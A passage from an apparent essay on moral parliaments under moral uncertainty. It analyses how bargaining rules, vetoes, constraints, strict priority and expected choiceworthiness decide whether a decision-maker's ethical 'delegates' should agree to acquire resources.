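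Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that avoids this result. Each delegate gets the same fraction of the most they could gain. In the example, both could gain at most 1 before and after the change, so the rule gives each of them 0.75 before and about 0.77 after. It is the only rule that satisfies the paper's four axioms, one of which prevents a delegate from losing in this kind of expansion.

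The protection is limited, though. If the new resources instead added a fourth option to the original three, worth 2 to the first delegate and nothing to the second, the first delegate's best case would double. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule takes account of best cases, so the scores would go from 0.75 each to about 1.09 for the first delegate and 0.55 for the second. The Nash solution would give 1 and 0.6. Under either rule, the second delegate would do worse because the first delegate's best case had improved.

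With money alone, and under fairly mild conditions, none of this happens. Suppose both delegates care only about the money they receive, each extra pound is worth no more to them than the last, and the disagreement point stays fixed as the fund grows. At the Nash solution, one more pound would raise each delegate's gain over the disagreement point by the same percentage, after weighting by credence. That percentage shrinks as a delegate gets more money. If the fund grew and one delegate got less than before, the other would have to get more, and another pound would then raise the first delegate's gain by a larger weighted percentage than the second's. That split could not be the Nash solution, so neither delegate gets less when the fund grows. If both value money in proportion to its quantity and score the disagreement point at 0, each gets a share equal to their credence, however large the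 fund becomes.

The condition about the disagreement point matters because a larger budget can leave a delegate worse off if another delegate's fallback improves. Suppose two equally weighted delegates have a budget of 1 and nothing to fall back on. The Nash solution gives them 0.5 each. If the budget doubles but the first delegate can now secure 1.5 without a deal, the Nash solution splits only the remaining 0.5, and the second delegate gets 0.25.

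The condition that there is only one good matters just as much, since resources in the relevant sense include skills, materials and influence as well as money. Suppose a unit of eye surgery takes two units of money and one of volunteers' time, while a unit of peat bog restoration takes one of money and two of time. With 12 units of each resource, the Nash solution gives the blindness delegate and the peat bog delegate 4 units each. Then the decision-maker doubles the money. Volunteers' time now limits what can be done, and surgery needs less of it per unit, so the Nash solution moves to 6 units of surgery and 3 of restoration, which leaves the peat bog delegate with a quarter less than before.

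*Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics* (Chun and Thomson, 1988) shows that this is a general problem. Under both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, two people dividing one commodity both gain when there is more of it, but this is not guaranteed when there are two or more commodities.

Moulin and Thomson (1988), in *Can everyone benefit from growth?*, proved that no rule can ensure that growth never hurts anyone if it also has to leave no mutual gains unused and make everyone at least as well off as they would be with an equal share of every resource. The surgery example shows why. After the money doubles, an equal share is 12 units of money and 6 of time, enough for 6 units of surgery. The rule has to give the blindness delegate at least that much, which leaves time for at most 3 units of restoration. If the volunteers had doubled instead, the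 rule would have to provide at least 6 units of restoration, leaving at most 3 of surgery. So if neither kind of growth is to hurt anyone, both delegates must start with no more than 3 units. But 4 units each was possible from the beginning, so a rule that started them at 3 would leave mutual gains unused.

Under the theorem, a parliament that treats the delegates as owners of equal shares and lets them trade can't guarantee that acquisition will benefit everyone. A particular acquisition won't necessarily make anyone lose, though, and the theorem isn't a problem if the decision-maker is only investing money.

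A rule that gives up the guarantee of an equal share can still protect everybody from growth. Chen and Maskin (1999), in *Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity in Economic Environments*, considered two bargainers who divide a stock of inputs and then use them separately. They required that the deal waste nothing, that identical bargainers do equally well, and that better technology never make either bargainer worse off. Only one rule meets all three requirements: give both bargainers the same score, as high as possible. But "the same score" means something only if the two theories' scores are on a common scale, and part of the appeal of the parliament was that it needed no such scale. (Chen and Maskin suggest setting each bargainer's best conceivable outcome to 1. One could do that for ethical theories, though a theory with no upper limit on value doesn't have a best conceivable outcome.)

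An easier remedy, which this view would recommend, is for the delegates to bargain over the new options before they acquire the resources, with today's deal as the disagreement point. In the first example, the second delegate lost because the delegates acquired the resources first and negotiated afterwards. If they bargain first, they start from 0.75 each instead of 0. The Nash solution then gives them about 0.79 and 0.76, so both should vote for the acquisition.

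### Running out of shared means

The optimistic view relied on the fact that many of the same means serve different ultimate aims. *Convergence and Compromise* argues that this agreement will probably break down as people grow richer and technology improves. For example, hedonism holds that a life goes well through pleasure, and preference-satisfaction theories hold that it goes well through getting what one wants. Today both recommend better physical health, though neither regards health as good in itself. Once everyone is healthy, people have to decide what to do next. A life that maximizes pleasure might resemble undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy. Such a life could be worse than an ordinary one according to preference-satisfaction theories.

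The essay also describes two hypothetical lists of improvements, each ordered by the priorities of a different view. Both lists might begin with curing the easily curable diseases and ending extreme poverty. Eventually the lists diverge, and after that a near-best future on one view may rule out a near-best future on the other.

The essay allows that this point could be very far from the world today. I think it clearly is for an ordinary donor. Jane could double her savings many times without running out of people who need nets, and her delegates can agree about malaria without agreeing about the best possible future. The argument is stronger for the very large gains Drexler has in mind. Those gains make it easier to satisfy delegates who want separate shares, but they also use up the projects that all the delegates would have supported.

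*Convergence and Compromise* points out that the same bargaining procedure can also give very different results before and after people get rich. Someone whose most pressing wants are limited can get most of what they care about from a small share today. Once those wants are satisfied, they may still want as much as possible of something, and a small share does much less to satisfy that want. Some moral theories have the same structure. For example, a delegate who wants first to end extreme poverty and then to have as many happy people as possible is easier to bargain with while extreme poverty still exists.

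Similar theories may not make the easiest partners, according to the essay. In its example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but disagree about which deity to worship, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie probably has more to gain from trading with Claudia than with Bob, because no single act of worship can satisfy both Annie and Bob. Similarly, two utilitarian delegates who disagree about what welfare is might find less to agree on than a utilitarian and an environmentalist would.

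### Other things the delegates could agree on

Acquisition isn't the only option that all the delegates could accept, so they may not have to put up with its drawbacks. The malaria nets are another such option, and there are at least two general kinds of alternative.

*Convergence and Compromise* describes hybrid goods, which two theories both value highly for different reasons. If one theory cares about bliss and another about wisdom, their delegates might create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Two delegates who value resources in proportion to their quantity, and who would otherwise spend half the budget each, can at most double what they get by creating a hybrid good, and only if it is perfect by both theories' standards. If they don't mind the delay, they can get the same gain by waiting for the fund to double, without having to invent a hybrid good.

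The other kind of use is one that everybody values a little. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), a note from Forethought, which also published *Convergence and Compromise*, describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilizations. They value a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, and they don't value anyone else's simulations at all. If they act independently, they all choose simulations. If they all switch, each gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of the shared good, which is a thousand times better by their own values.

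In a second example, ten billion people have $100 trillion between them. For each person, a dollar spent on their own simulations is worth 0.025, and a dollar spent on the shared good is worth five trillionths. Without coordination, they spend $4 trillion on basic needs, $96 trillion on simulations and nothing on the shared good. But if everyone agrees to match everyone else, each dollar someone contributes brings ten billion dollars to the shared good, which that person values at 0.05, twice as much as a dollar spent on simulations. Under this agreement, the group puts $99 trillion into the shared good and $1 trillion into basic needs.

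Moral parliaments are much smaller, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose a delegate could spend a share *s* of the budget on their favourite cause, and regards a shared cause as *v* times as good per pound. They should agree to put the whole budget into the shared cause if *v* is at least *s*. Delegates for a theory with 5% credence should therefore accept any shared cause they regard as at least 0.05 times as good as their favourite, while delegates for a theory with 60% credence should require at least 0.6. The donor's third charity passes easily because both groups of delegates score it at 0.8. Malaria nets would fail if Jane's two programmes didn't interfere with each other, because each delegate controls half the money and regards nets as only 0.3 times as good as their favourite.

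Forethought sees free-riding as the main obstacle. Each party would like the others to fund the shared good while it carries on with its own simulations, and some might even change their values so that nobody asks them to contribute. Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can solve this and leans towards taxation. This is less of a problem for a moral parliament, because one decision-maker holds the entire budget and the delegates can't change what they value.

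It also has to contain some shared values to begin with. Forethought accepts that people whose values diverge completely would have nothing to coordinate on. But delegates in that position might still agree to double a fund and split it. Acquisition has an advantage over the alternatives here because the delegates don't need a common ultimate aim, as long as they don't undo each other's work.

When the delegates have a shared cause, they can both fund it and acquire resources, one after the other. Suppose two delegates each control half of a budget that will double if they wait. They have independent favourite causes, regard a third cause as 0.8 times as good as their favourite, and put a weight of 0.7 on later use.

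| Plan | Value to each delegate |
|---|---|
| Split the budget now | 0.5 |
| Fund the shared cause now | 0.8 |
| Wait, then split the doubled budget | 0.7 |
| Wait, then fund the shared cause | 1.12 |

Waiting and then splitting the resources is better than splitting them today but worse than funding the shared cause today. Waiting turns out best only if the delegates can still agree on the shared cause later, but a 24% chance of agreement is enough to justify the risk. With the same weight on later use, Jane's delegates would need a chance of about 71%, because they get nothing if their deal over the nets falls through.

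## The view that vetoes and constraints narrow or block the agreement

Under the acceptance rule above, some share of the fund will persuade nearly every delegate to wait if the fund grows enough. But some ethical theories forbid certain ways of getting resources, such as fraud, however well the decision-maker would spend the proceeds. Delegates for these theories might accept only a narrow range of plans, or none at all.

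How much this matters depends on what a delegate can do about a plan their theory forbids. They might only be able to give it a low score, or they might have a veto or a constraint on their side, and these three are easy to confuse.

A low score means only that a theory ranks a plan poorly. That theory's delegate will vote against the plan, and may trade away votes on other motions to stop it, but the other delegates can outvote them. They can also get the delegate to accept the plan by offering something the theory ranks highly enough to make up for it.

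A veto is the power to block any proposal. The others can't outvote a delegate who has one, but they can still offer the delegate something in return for not using it. The veto can block even plans that the delegate quite likes.

A constraint removes certain options before the bargaining starts. No delegates can restore those options by voting or making a deal, not even the delegates whose theory inspired the constraint. But the constraint gives those delegates no extra power over the remaining options.

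| | Can the others outvote it? | Can they buy it off? | Can the delegate use it to win concessions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low score | Yes | Yes | Only by trading votes |
| Veto | No | Yes | Yes |
| Constraint | No | No | No |

Delegates in Newberry and Ord's parliament have only their scores and their votes. Even the No Pork view has no veto, so Kira would have eaten the pork pie if her other 80 delegates had all wanted it.

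Kaczmarek and colleagues write that in Nash bargaining, the outcome has to be acceptable to all the bargainers. In effect, this gives every theory a veto, however little credence the decision-maker has in it.

### Three plans

Suppose a decision-maker has 80% credence in a permissive theory and 20% in a constraint theory that forbids deceiving people for money. They could stay where they are, take the best-paid honest job, or take the best-paid job on offer, which involves misleading customers.

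| Option | Permissive theory | Constraint theory |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted acquisition (the dishonest job) | 10 | −100 |
| Restricted acquisition (the honest job) | 7 | 1 |
| No acquisition | 0 | 0 |

Assume that the decision-maker stays put if the delegates have to agree and fail to. (Other assumptions about failure would change the bargaining.)

If the constraint theory has only its low score and a majority vote decides, the dishonest job wins by 80 votes to 20. The constraint delegates would give up a lot on other motions to prevent this, but without other motions they have nothing to offer.

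A constraint against deception takes the dishonest job off the agenda. All 100 delegates then vote for the honest job, with scores of 7 and 1.

A veto can lead to the same result. The constraint delegate blocks the dishonest job, the permissive delegate proposes the honest one, and both accept it. But the constraint delegate could also threaten to block the honest job unless the permissive delegate makes a concession, such as giving part of the salary to causes that the constraint theory favours. Suppose that in this trade, each point the permissive theory gives up adds one point on the constraint theory's scale, which doesn't imply that a point is worth the same on both scales. If the talks fail, the permissive theory loses 7 and the constraint theory loses only 1. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that a party with little to gain from an agreement has a stronger bargaining position.

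The value of the threat depends on how we model the bargaining. The two scores always add up to 8, so the Nash solution weighted by credence gives the permissive theory 80% of that, or 6.4, and the constraint theory 1.6. With equal weights, each gets 4. Equal weights seem to fit a veto better, because a veto blocks a plan completely whether the theory behind it has 20% credence or 2%.

The permissive delegate might refuse to give in, since the constraint delegate would also lose a point by blocking the honest job. Still, such threats worried people who thought about the parliament early on. A commenter on *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* mentions the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's concern that delegates could threaten to vote "no" on something important so that others would desperately buy their votes.

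We could easily fix this by stipulating that delegates are honest about their rankings and may veto only plans that their own theory ranks below the fallback. The constraint delegate then can't veto the honest job, and the veto gives the same result as the constraint.

The remedy doesn't help when the objection is sincere. Suppose the constraint theory's score for the honest job were −1 instead of 1, perhaps because getting richer is slightly corrupting under that theory. A sincere veto would then block both jobs, and the decision-maker would take neither. The permissive theory would lose all 7 points because of a two-point change in the other theory's score.

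By contrast, a constraint against deception would still allow the honest job, since it breaks no rule and the permissive delegates can outvote a mild objection by 80 to 20. Vetoes and constraints therefore give the same result only when every theory ranks the restricted plan at least as high as the fallback.

Under a veto, the permissive delegate can get the honest job approved by offering something in exchange. On the same terms of trade, a concession of 2 points would leave the two theories with 5 and 1, which both prefer to nothing. No such offer could get the dishonest job approved, because the permissive delegate would have to provide at least 100 points and has only 10 to gain.

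### How vetoes add up

Now suppose that ten delegates for ten different theories each have a veto, and each independently rejects 20% of the possible plans. A plan survives with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%. If the plans' chances are also independent of one another, the delegates' prospects look like this:

| Plans considered | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
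| 10 | 1.1 | 32% |
| 20 | 2.1 | 10% |
| 30 | 3.2 | 3% |

The prospects for agreement are less bleak than the 11% suggests. Delegates can propose new plans, so with enough searching they will probably find one that everybody can accept. Their objections may also overlap. Theories that forbid fraud presumably forbid much the same frauds, and if all ten delegates rejected the same fifth of the plans, 80% would survive. At the other extreme, if five delegates each rejected a different fifth, no plans would survive. More searching won't help if a delegate objects to something that all the plans have in common, such as getting richer.

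The effect of a veto also depends on when delegates may use it. If the delegates for Kira's four views could each block whatever their view considers impermissible, she could not order anything for dinner, because every dish on the menu is impermissible under at least two of the views. A veto that delegates can use only against plans worse than the fallback is much narrower, but it requires specifying the fallback.

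Delegates can also use a veto to demand concessions. If a plan needs the signatures of all ten delegates and would give each of them one point, which they can transfer freely, then once nine have signed, the tenth can demand almost all nine of their points, since they would otherwise get nothing. Every delegate would therefore like to sign last, and the plan may fail even though nobody objects to it.

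Unanimity can fail even when nobody is holding out for more. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), language models played 60 games in which an offer needed everyone's vote. An offer that would have benefited all of them passed in only one game. When the researchers added counts to the information shown, such offers passed in 37 of the 60. In a later set of 60 games, in which both versions carried the same reminder of the voting threshold, such offers passed in 6 games without the counts and 31 with them. The models were evidently missing good deals. We can stipulate that imaginary delegates never miss such deals, but a person working out what the delegates would agree to could easily miss them.

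Vetoes also favour inaction, because a delegate can block an acquisition they dislike but can't block the failure to make one they think is urgent. Extending the veto to cover inaction could rule out every option. In the version of the example where the honest job scores −1, the constraint delegate would block both jobs and the permissive delegate would block staying put. Someone therefore has to exempt one option from the vetoes.

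Exempting inaction suits theories on which doing nothing is harmless, but not a theory on which a smaller donation means that more children die of malaria. Someone who maximizes expected choiceworthiness exempts no option and would choose the honest job in both versions of the example.

Finally, if each theory gets one veto, a theory can gain power by splitting. Take the original example, in which the honest job scores 7 and 1 and the two veto-holders have equal bargaining power. They end up with 4 points each. Now divide the constraint theory into four nearly identical variants with 5% credence each. They all want the same concession, but each has its own veto. The Nash solution now maximizes

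(7 − x) × (1 + x)^4

where *x* is what the permissive theory concedes. The best value of *x* is 5.4, which leaves the permissive theory with 1.6 and each variant with 6.4. These are the credence-weighted scores the other way round, and the decision-maker's total credence in the constraint theory is still 20%.

### Limiting the veto

One reply is to give vetoes only to theories that meet a credence threshold. At most ten theories can meet a threshold of 10%, and at most four can meet one of 25%. With four or fewer veto-holders, each independently rejecting a fifth of plans, at least 41% of plans remain on average. The constraint theory in the example would keep its veto only under the lower threshold.

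If vetoes require a threshold of credence, splitting a theory into variants weakens it instead of strengthening it. With a 20% threshold, a theory with 24% credence has a veto, but loses it if we split the theory into two variants with 12% each. This is hardly an improvement, because the result still depends on how we count theories. Newberry and Ord raise the same difficulty against following the theory one finds most probable, because someone who is nearly sure of utilitarianism, but counts its versions separately, could have to act as an egoist.

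A supermajority rule avoids this by counting delegates rather than theories. If a plan needs two-thirds of 100 votes, any 34 delegates can block it, whatever they call their theories. Holdouts also lose most of the power they have under unanimity, where every vote is always needed. When a result depends on a single vote, every vote is valuable, but a commenter on *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* pointed out that this value falls to zero as soon as one vote is traded.

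The dishonest job has 80 votes, so it easily passes a two-thirds test. Blocking it would require a threshold above 80%, which would let any other group with 20 votes block proposals too.

In 1981, the economist Hervé Moulin proposed a more graduated rule that gives larger groups more power to block options. *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) explains that the rule is meant to protect every group from very bad outcomes in proportion to its size. Roughly, 20% of voters can block an option if they all prefer more than 80% of the options to it, and 60% can block it if they all prefer more than 40% of the options to it. Moulin proved that at least one option always remains unblocked.

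In the example, the dishonest job is the only option left unblocked. To block it, the 20 constraint delegates would have to prefer more than 80% of the options to it, but they prefer only two of the three (67%). The 80 permissive delegates can block both the honest job and staying put, because they need to prefer only more than 20% of the options to each. The constraint delegates would need more than a third of the seats to block the dishonest job. Because the rule uses only rankings, it makes no difference that the constraint theory scores the dishonest job at −100 rather than −0.1.

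A longer list of plans would help a little. With ten plans, the constraint delegates could block the one they liked least, but if four were versions of the dishonest job, they could block only one of those four. Dividing options more finely therefore changes the outcome, much as dividing theories does when each theory has a veto.

A stronger version of Moulin's veto rule could block every option. In *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots*, Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong (2025) imagine two voters who rank three candidates in opposite orders. Under Moulin's rule, the middle candidate survives because the voters don't agree on anyone better. The stronger rule would let a group block a candidate whenever each member preferred enough other candidates, even if the members preferred different ones. Each voter could then block the other's favourite alone, and the two could block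 the middle candidate together.

Other work seeks a compromise between protecting minorities and letting majorities decide. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) describes a family of rules with an adjustable setting that trades one off against the other. It also notes that researchers have applied Moulin's rule to siting wind farms and managing spent nuclear fuel. One rule in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) gives small groups blocking power in proportion to their size and approaches an ordinary majority threshold as a group nears half the voters. It is an open question whether a natural rule could do the same for a two-thirds threshold.

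Another difficulty is that a parliament whose delegates can keep proposing plans has no fixed list from which to calculate 80%. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) address the similar problem of choosing a statement that a divided population can accept when the possible statements are practically unlimited. Their algorithm samples voters and statements, and with high probability finds a statement that approximately satisfies Moulin's rule. In a moral parliament that used this method, a theory's power to block a plan would depend on how often each kind of plan came up.

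Side payments are the most flexible of these replies because they let the delegates agree on the honest job even when it scores −1 under the constraint theory, and both sides gain. But a payment has to be something the recipient wants. In one case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a delegate for Peter Singer's utilitarianism wants a delegate for commonsense morality to give up a new car and save a child's life. The commonsense delegate is indifferent, and the Singerian has nothing to offer in return. A delegate whose theory consists entirely of prohibitions may be even harder to compensate, because it only wants the decision-maker not to do certain things. The other delegates could promise to avoid forbidden acts elsewhere, but only if they had been planning some.

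### Prohibitions and numerical scores

The −100 in the example represents a prohibition poorly. If staying put scores 0 and the honest job scores 1, the constraint delegate would accept a gamble with a 1 in 101 chance of the dishonest job and the honest job otherwise, because its expected score is also 0. An absolute prohibition on deception would presumably rule out even a one-in-a-million chance of it in return for a slightly better salary.

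Replacing −100 with minus infinity overcorrects. A plan with a one-in-a-million chance of deception would then score minus infinity, the same as a plan certain to involve it, so the delegate would have no reason to prefer the safer plan.

A related complaint in the forum thread is that finite scores can't represent a person who refuses to lie even when one lie now would prevent ten later. Commenters suggested several repairs, including different sizes of infinity, so that one lie is infinitely bad and ten lies are infinitely worse. But this might well favor telling one lie to prevent ten, which the person refuses to do.

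Another suggestion was to have the delegates vote on complete courses of action, with those of the prohibiting theory giving 1 to every acceptable course and 0 to every unacceptable one. In our example, the constraint theory's delegates would give 0 to the dishonest job and 1 to the other two options. Staying put is the disagreement point, so the honest job gives the constraint theory no gain, and the Nash product is zero. The Nash formula therefore ranks the honest job and staying put equally, although the honest job scores 7 points higher under the permissive theory. We could fix this by discarding the unacceptable options and letting the permissive theory's delegates choose from the rest, but that would replace the bargain with a constraint.

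A third commenter proposed treating such a theory as a faction that always votes for the one right option and never makes deals. The commenter recognized that this faction would win every vote if it held more than half the seats, but otherwise thought the arrangement reasonable. However, a faction with 20 seats would lose every vote against a united 80.

The formal proposals mostly leave these theories out. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that every theory handles risk by maximizing an expected score. They call this "a little awkward", because a decision-maker may have some credence in theories that handle risk differently, but they say they don't know how to avoid the assumption. They add that MEC has the same problem. Kaczmarek and colleagues observe that absolutist theories only classify options as permitted or prohibited. For simplicity, their model covers only theories that measure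 how much better one option is than another.

Their trolley case shows what happens when there is no middle ground. A runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless someone pushes a man called George in front of it. The decision-maker has 10% credence in a theory that requires the push and 90% in a theory that forbids it. Dangling George's legs over the track, so that he survives and one stranger dies, would still violate his rights, so it is not a middle ground. The two delegates have nothing to trade, so a lottery would leave a 10% chance that the decision-maker pushes him. One of the three philosophers finds that plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They also offer a version in which the decision-maker takes whichever option is most likely to win the lottery, which here means not pushing George.

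That case involves no doubt about the facts, but most ways of acquiring resources carry some risk of wrongdoing. An investor, for example, can't rule out that a company is defrauding its customers. Many philosophers think that theories with absolute prohibitions give no satisfactory advice about such risks. Lee-Stronach defends these theories in *Morality, Uncertainty*, arguing that critics have lumped several types of them together. The paper also proves results about what each type can and can't do.

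### Strict priority

Another way to avoid weighing a prohibition against other considerations is to rank the theories. The highest-ranked theory decides, and a lower-ranked one matters only where the theories above it are indifferent. Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, built this into a planning system for machines. The people responsible for the machine rank the moral theories, with ties allowed, and the ranking replaces credences.

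One example is an old dilemma about a diabetic called Hal, who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In the simple version, a fresh supply will arrive in two hours. If Hal waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour, so he has a 16% chance of surviving. If he steals the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die.

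If each death counts as −10, stealing has an expected score of −5 and waiting has one of −8.4. Utilitarianism therefore favours stealing, while an absolute rule against theft favours waiting. Hal should follow whichever of the two ranks higher, and if that is the rule, he should wait however much his odds improve.

If the theories rank equally, the system compares plans by the regrets they could lead to. A possible outcome counts as an objection to a plan if, according to some theory, another plan could have turned out better and was also the better bet beforehand. The system adds up the objections, weighted by the probability of each outcome, and picks the plan with the lowest total. If a plan is better according to a higher-ranked theory, that cancels any objections to it from lower-ranked theories.

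Kolker and colleagues tested this on a longer version, in which Hal might get caught and could leave money for Carla. They treated Hal's welfare and Carla's as separate theories.

| Ranking | What Hal does | Weighted objections |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare equal | Steals | 0.109 |
| Hal's welfare first | Steals | 0 |
| Carla's welfare first | Waits | 0 |
| Both equal, plus an equal rule against stealing | Steals | 0.237 |

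When Carla's welfare ranks first, Hal has to stay at home because the system allows no risk to Carla for his sake. When the rule against stealing has only equal rank, Hal still steals, but the objections more than double. The dilemma remains even where the count of objections is zero, because the losing theory still objects but the system no longer counts its objections.

The ranking always produces a plan, but a constraint might rule out every plan. Kolker and colleagues draw this contrast between their system and one that maximizes reward subject to a single moral principle.

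In the example of the three plans, putting the constraint theory first leads to the honest job if that theory scores the job at 1, and to staying put if it scores the job at −1. In the second case, the permissive theory's 7 points have no effect on the result, and neither would 7 million. Strict priority is much stronger than a constraint because the higher-ranked theory settles every question on which it has any preference. It is moderate only if that theory is indifferent about most things. A constraint theory that prohibited deception and was otherwise indifferent would leave the choice between the honest job and staying put to the permissive theory.

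Kolker and colleagues also model the absolute rule so that any chance of a violation counts as a violation. Hal can be certain of not stealing by staying at home. But someone choosing between jobs may risk deceiving a customer in every job, including their current one. Every option would then violate the rule equally, and the permissive theory would break the tie in favor of the dishonest job.

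## The view that expected choiceworthiness gives the same answer

On the fourth view, maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) leads to the same decision as the parliament. If nearly every ethical theory has a use for more resources, then averaging the theories' scores should also favour acquiring them, so a decision-maker may not need delegates to bargain.

Expected choiceworthiness gives the same answer as a moral parliament whenever every delegate gains, and a short proof shows this. The answers often differ when some delegates lose or a third option is available. The two methods also tend to spend the resources differently afterwards.

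### Where the two methods must agree

Suppose that acquiring resources is at least as choiceworthy as some alternative according to every theory, and more choiceworthy according to at least one theory with positive credence. Let Dᵢ be acquisition's lead over the alternative on theory *i*'s own scale, pᵢ the credence in that theory, and kᵢ the exchange rate that converts its points into a common unit. Acquisition's lead in expected choiceworthiness is then

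p₁k₁D₁ + p₂k₂D₂ + …

Exchange rates are positive, and credences and leads are never negative, so no term in the sum is negative. At least one term is positive, so the sum is positive and MEC prefers acquisition. The theories' zero points don't matter because the sum contains only differences between scores.

The decision-maker needs to assume only that exchange rates exist, not know what they are, so the usual difficulty of comparing theories is not a problem here. MacAskill and colleagues call the principle Dominance, and use it to criticize the rule of following one's most probable theory. If the most probable theory permits two options and a less probable theory forbids one of them, the rule allows either, even though there is nothing to gain by risking the forbidden one.

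Conversely, MEC favours acquisition at every exchange rate only if no delegate objects to it. If even one theory with positive credence ranks the alternative higher, MEC will favour the alternative when that theory's exchange rate is large enough.

In the doubling example, where waiting gives each cause 1 instead of 0.5, MEC ranks waiting and then splitting above splitting today, whatever the credences. But the proof compares only two options at a time. In the later version with a shared cause, funding that cause immediately was worth 0.8 to each delegate, compared with 0.7 for waiting and then splitting. By the same proof, MEC ranks funding the shared cause higher.

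MEC can also recommend acquisition when a delegate objects. If the patient and urgent delegates would each get half of a doubled fund, waiting raises the patient delegate's score from 0.5 to 1 and lowers the urgent delegate's from 0.5 to 0.4. If their scales match, MEC prefers waiting to splitting the money today unless credence in the urgent theory exceeds about 83%. In a parliament that needed both delegates' consent, the urgent delegate could insist on at least 62.5% of the doubled fund. MEC doesn't require anyone's consent, so the decision-maker has no reason to offer that larger share.

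### A compromise worth 0.7

The overlap extends beyond unanimous cases. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, two theories each score their own favourite option at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a third option at 0.7. The third option could be acquiring resources, and the favourites could be two ways of spending today's money.

Suppose for now that a point is worth the same on both scales, and let *p* be the credence in the first theory. The expected choiceworthiness is *p* for the first theory's favourite, 1 − *p* for the second theory's favourite, and 0.7 for acquisition. MEC therefore chooses acquisition whenever *p* is between 0.3 and 0.7. The Nash solution chooses it in exactly the same range if a failure to agree is worth 0 on both scales.

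Outside that range, the methods diverge.

| Credence in the first theory | MEC | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Acquire | Acquire |
| 80% | First theory's favourite | 2/3 chance of acquiring, 1/3 chance of the first theory's favourite |
| 90% | First theory's favourite | 1/3 chance of acquiring, 2/3 chance of the first theory's favourite |

To get the second row, let *q* be the chance of acquiring resources. The first theory's expected score is 1 − 0.3q and the second's is 0.7q, and the product (1 − 0.3q)^0.8 × (0.7q)^0.2 is largest when *q* is 2/3. The two theories then score 0.8 and about 0.47, compared with 1 and 0 under MEC. A decision-maker who dislikes lotteries could take whichever option the lottery makes more likely, as Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest for cases like the trolley. Such a decision-maker would acquire resources if their credence in the first theory were below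 85%, whereas MEC recommends acquiring them only below 70%.

MEC and the Nash solution both choose acquisition when credence in the first theory is between 30% and 70%, but this exact match depends partly on the numbers used. If a point on the second theory's scale were worth ten points on the first's, MEC would choose acquisition only between about 81% and 96%, while the Nash range would stay the same. The ranges also differ if the theories gain unequally from the compromise. If acquisition is worth 0.8 to the first theory and 0.6 to the second, and points on the two scales are worth the same, MEC chooses it between 33% and 75%, and the Nash solution between 40% and 80%.

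### Does MEC miss compromises?

Newberry and Ord argue that MEC has trouble finding compromises at all. They plot each option as a point on a graph, with one theory's score on each axis. Options with the same expected choiceworthiness lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the credences and the exchange rate. To find the option that MEC recommends, we slide such a line inwards from beyond all the options until it touches one.

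Usually it touches an extreme option first. No slope selects a compromise below the line joining two extremes, and only a narrow range of slopes selects one above it. Newberry and Ord think that either compromise could be more appropriate than both extremes if each extreme is "barely conscionable" according to one of the theories.

The complaint is weak for compromises below the line. If a compromise is worth 0.4 to each theory, both delegates would rather toss a coin between their favourites, which gives each theory 0.5 on average. The compromise would also do badly in Newberry and Ord's parliament, where delegates expect a lottery weighted by credence. In a lottery between two favourites, the larger group can expect at least 0.5, so it has no reason to accept 0.4, and the smaller group can't impose the compromise.

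Above the line, MEC chooses a compromise worth *m* to both theories when the credence in each is between 1 − *m* and *m*. This range is narrow when the compromise barely beats the coin toss, running from 45% to 55% at *m* = 0.55, but it widens to between 10% and 90% at *m* = 0.9. If the choice is between spending today's whole budget on one cause and splitting a doubled budget later, waiting gives each delegate as much as outright victory would today, so MEC never prefers spending the money now.

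When lotteries are available, some exchange rate always makes the Nash solution one of MEC's best options. In the 80% case above, that rate is about 1.7. If a point on the second theory's scale is worth 1.7 points on the first's, acquisition and the first theory's favourite have the same expected choiceworthiness, and so does any lottery between them. The bargainers reach compromises that MEC misses because their effective exchange rate changes with the options, while MEC's stays fixed unless the decision-maker also derives it from the options.

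The Nash solution also doesn't really capture the feeling some may still have that a mediocre option is better than a coin toss between two terrible ones. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the solution is equivalent to maximizing the average logarithm of the theories' gains, weighted by credence. This makes the decision-maker cautious about which theory is correct but not about the facts.

They give an example with two equally probable theories and two equally probable states of the world. One act scores 2 and 1 on the two theories in the first state, and 1 and 2 in the second. Another act scores 2 and 1 in both states. If the theories' scales match, both acts have an expected choiceworthiness of 1.5, so MEC ranks them equally. With a disagreement point of 0, the Nash product is 1.5 for the first act and about 1.41 for the second, so the Nash solution ranks the first higher.

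However, the Nash solution does not favor a safe investment over one that might ruin every cause at once. If one investment is certain to give both theories 1.5 and another gives both of them either 3 or nothing on a single coin toss, it ranks the two equally. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this as a drawback. People who want to play it safe under moral uncertainty presumably want to avoid that sort of gamble too.

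### The three job options under MEC

The choice between an honest job, a dishonest job and staying put is a harder test of the fourth view, because one delegate has a strong objection. With 80% credence in the permissive theory and 20% in the theory that forbids deception, the scores given earlier lead to these totals:

- dishonest job: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12
- honest job: 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8
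- staying put: 0

MEC therefore recommends the honest job, as a constraint or a sincere veto would. Under a simple majority vote the dishonest job would win by 80 votes to 20, so here MEC protects the minority theory better than the parliament does.

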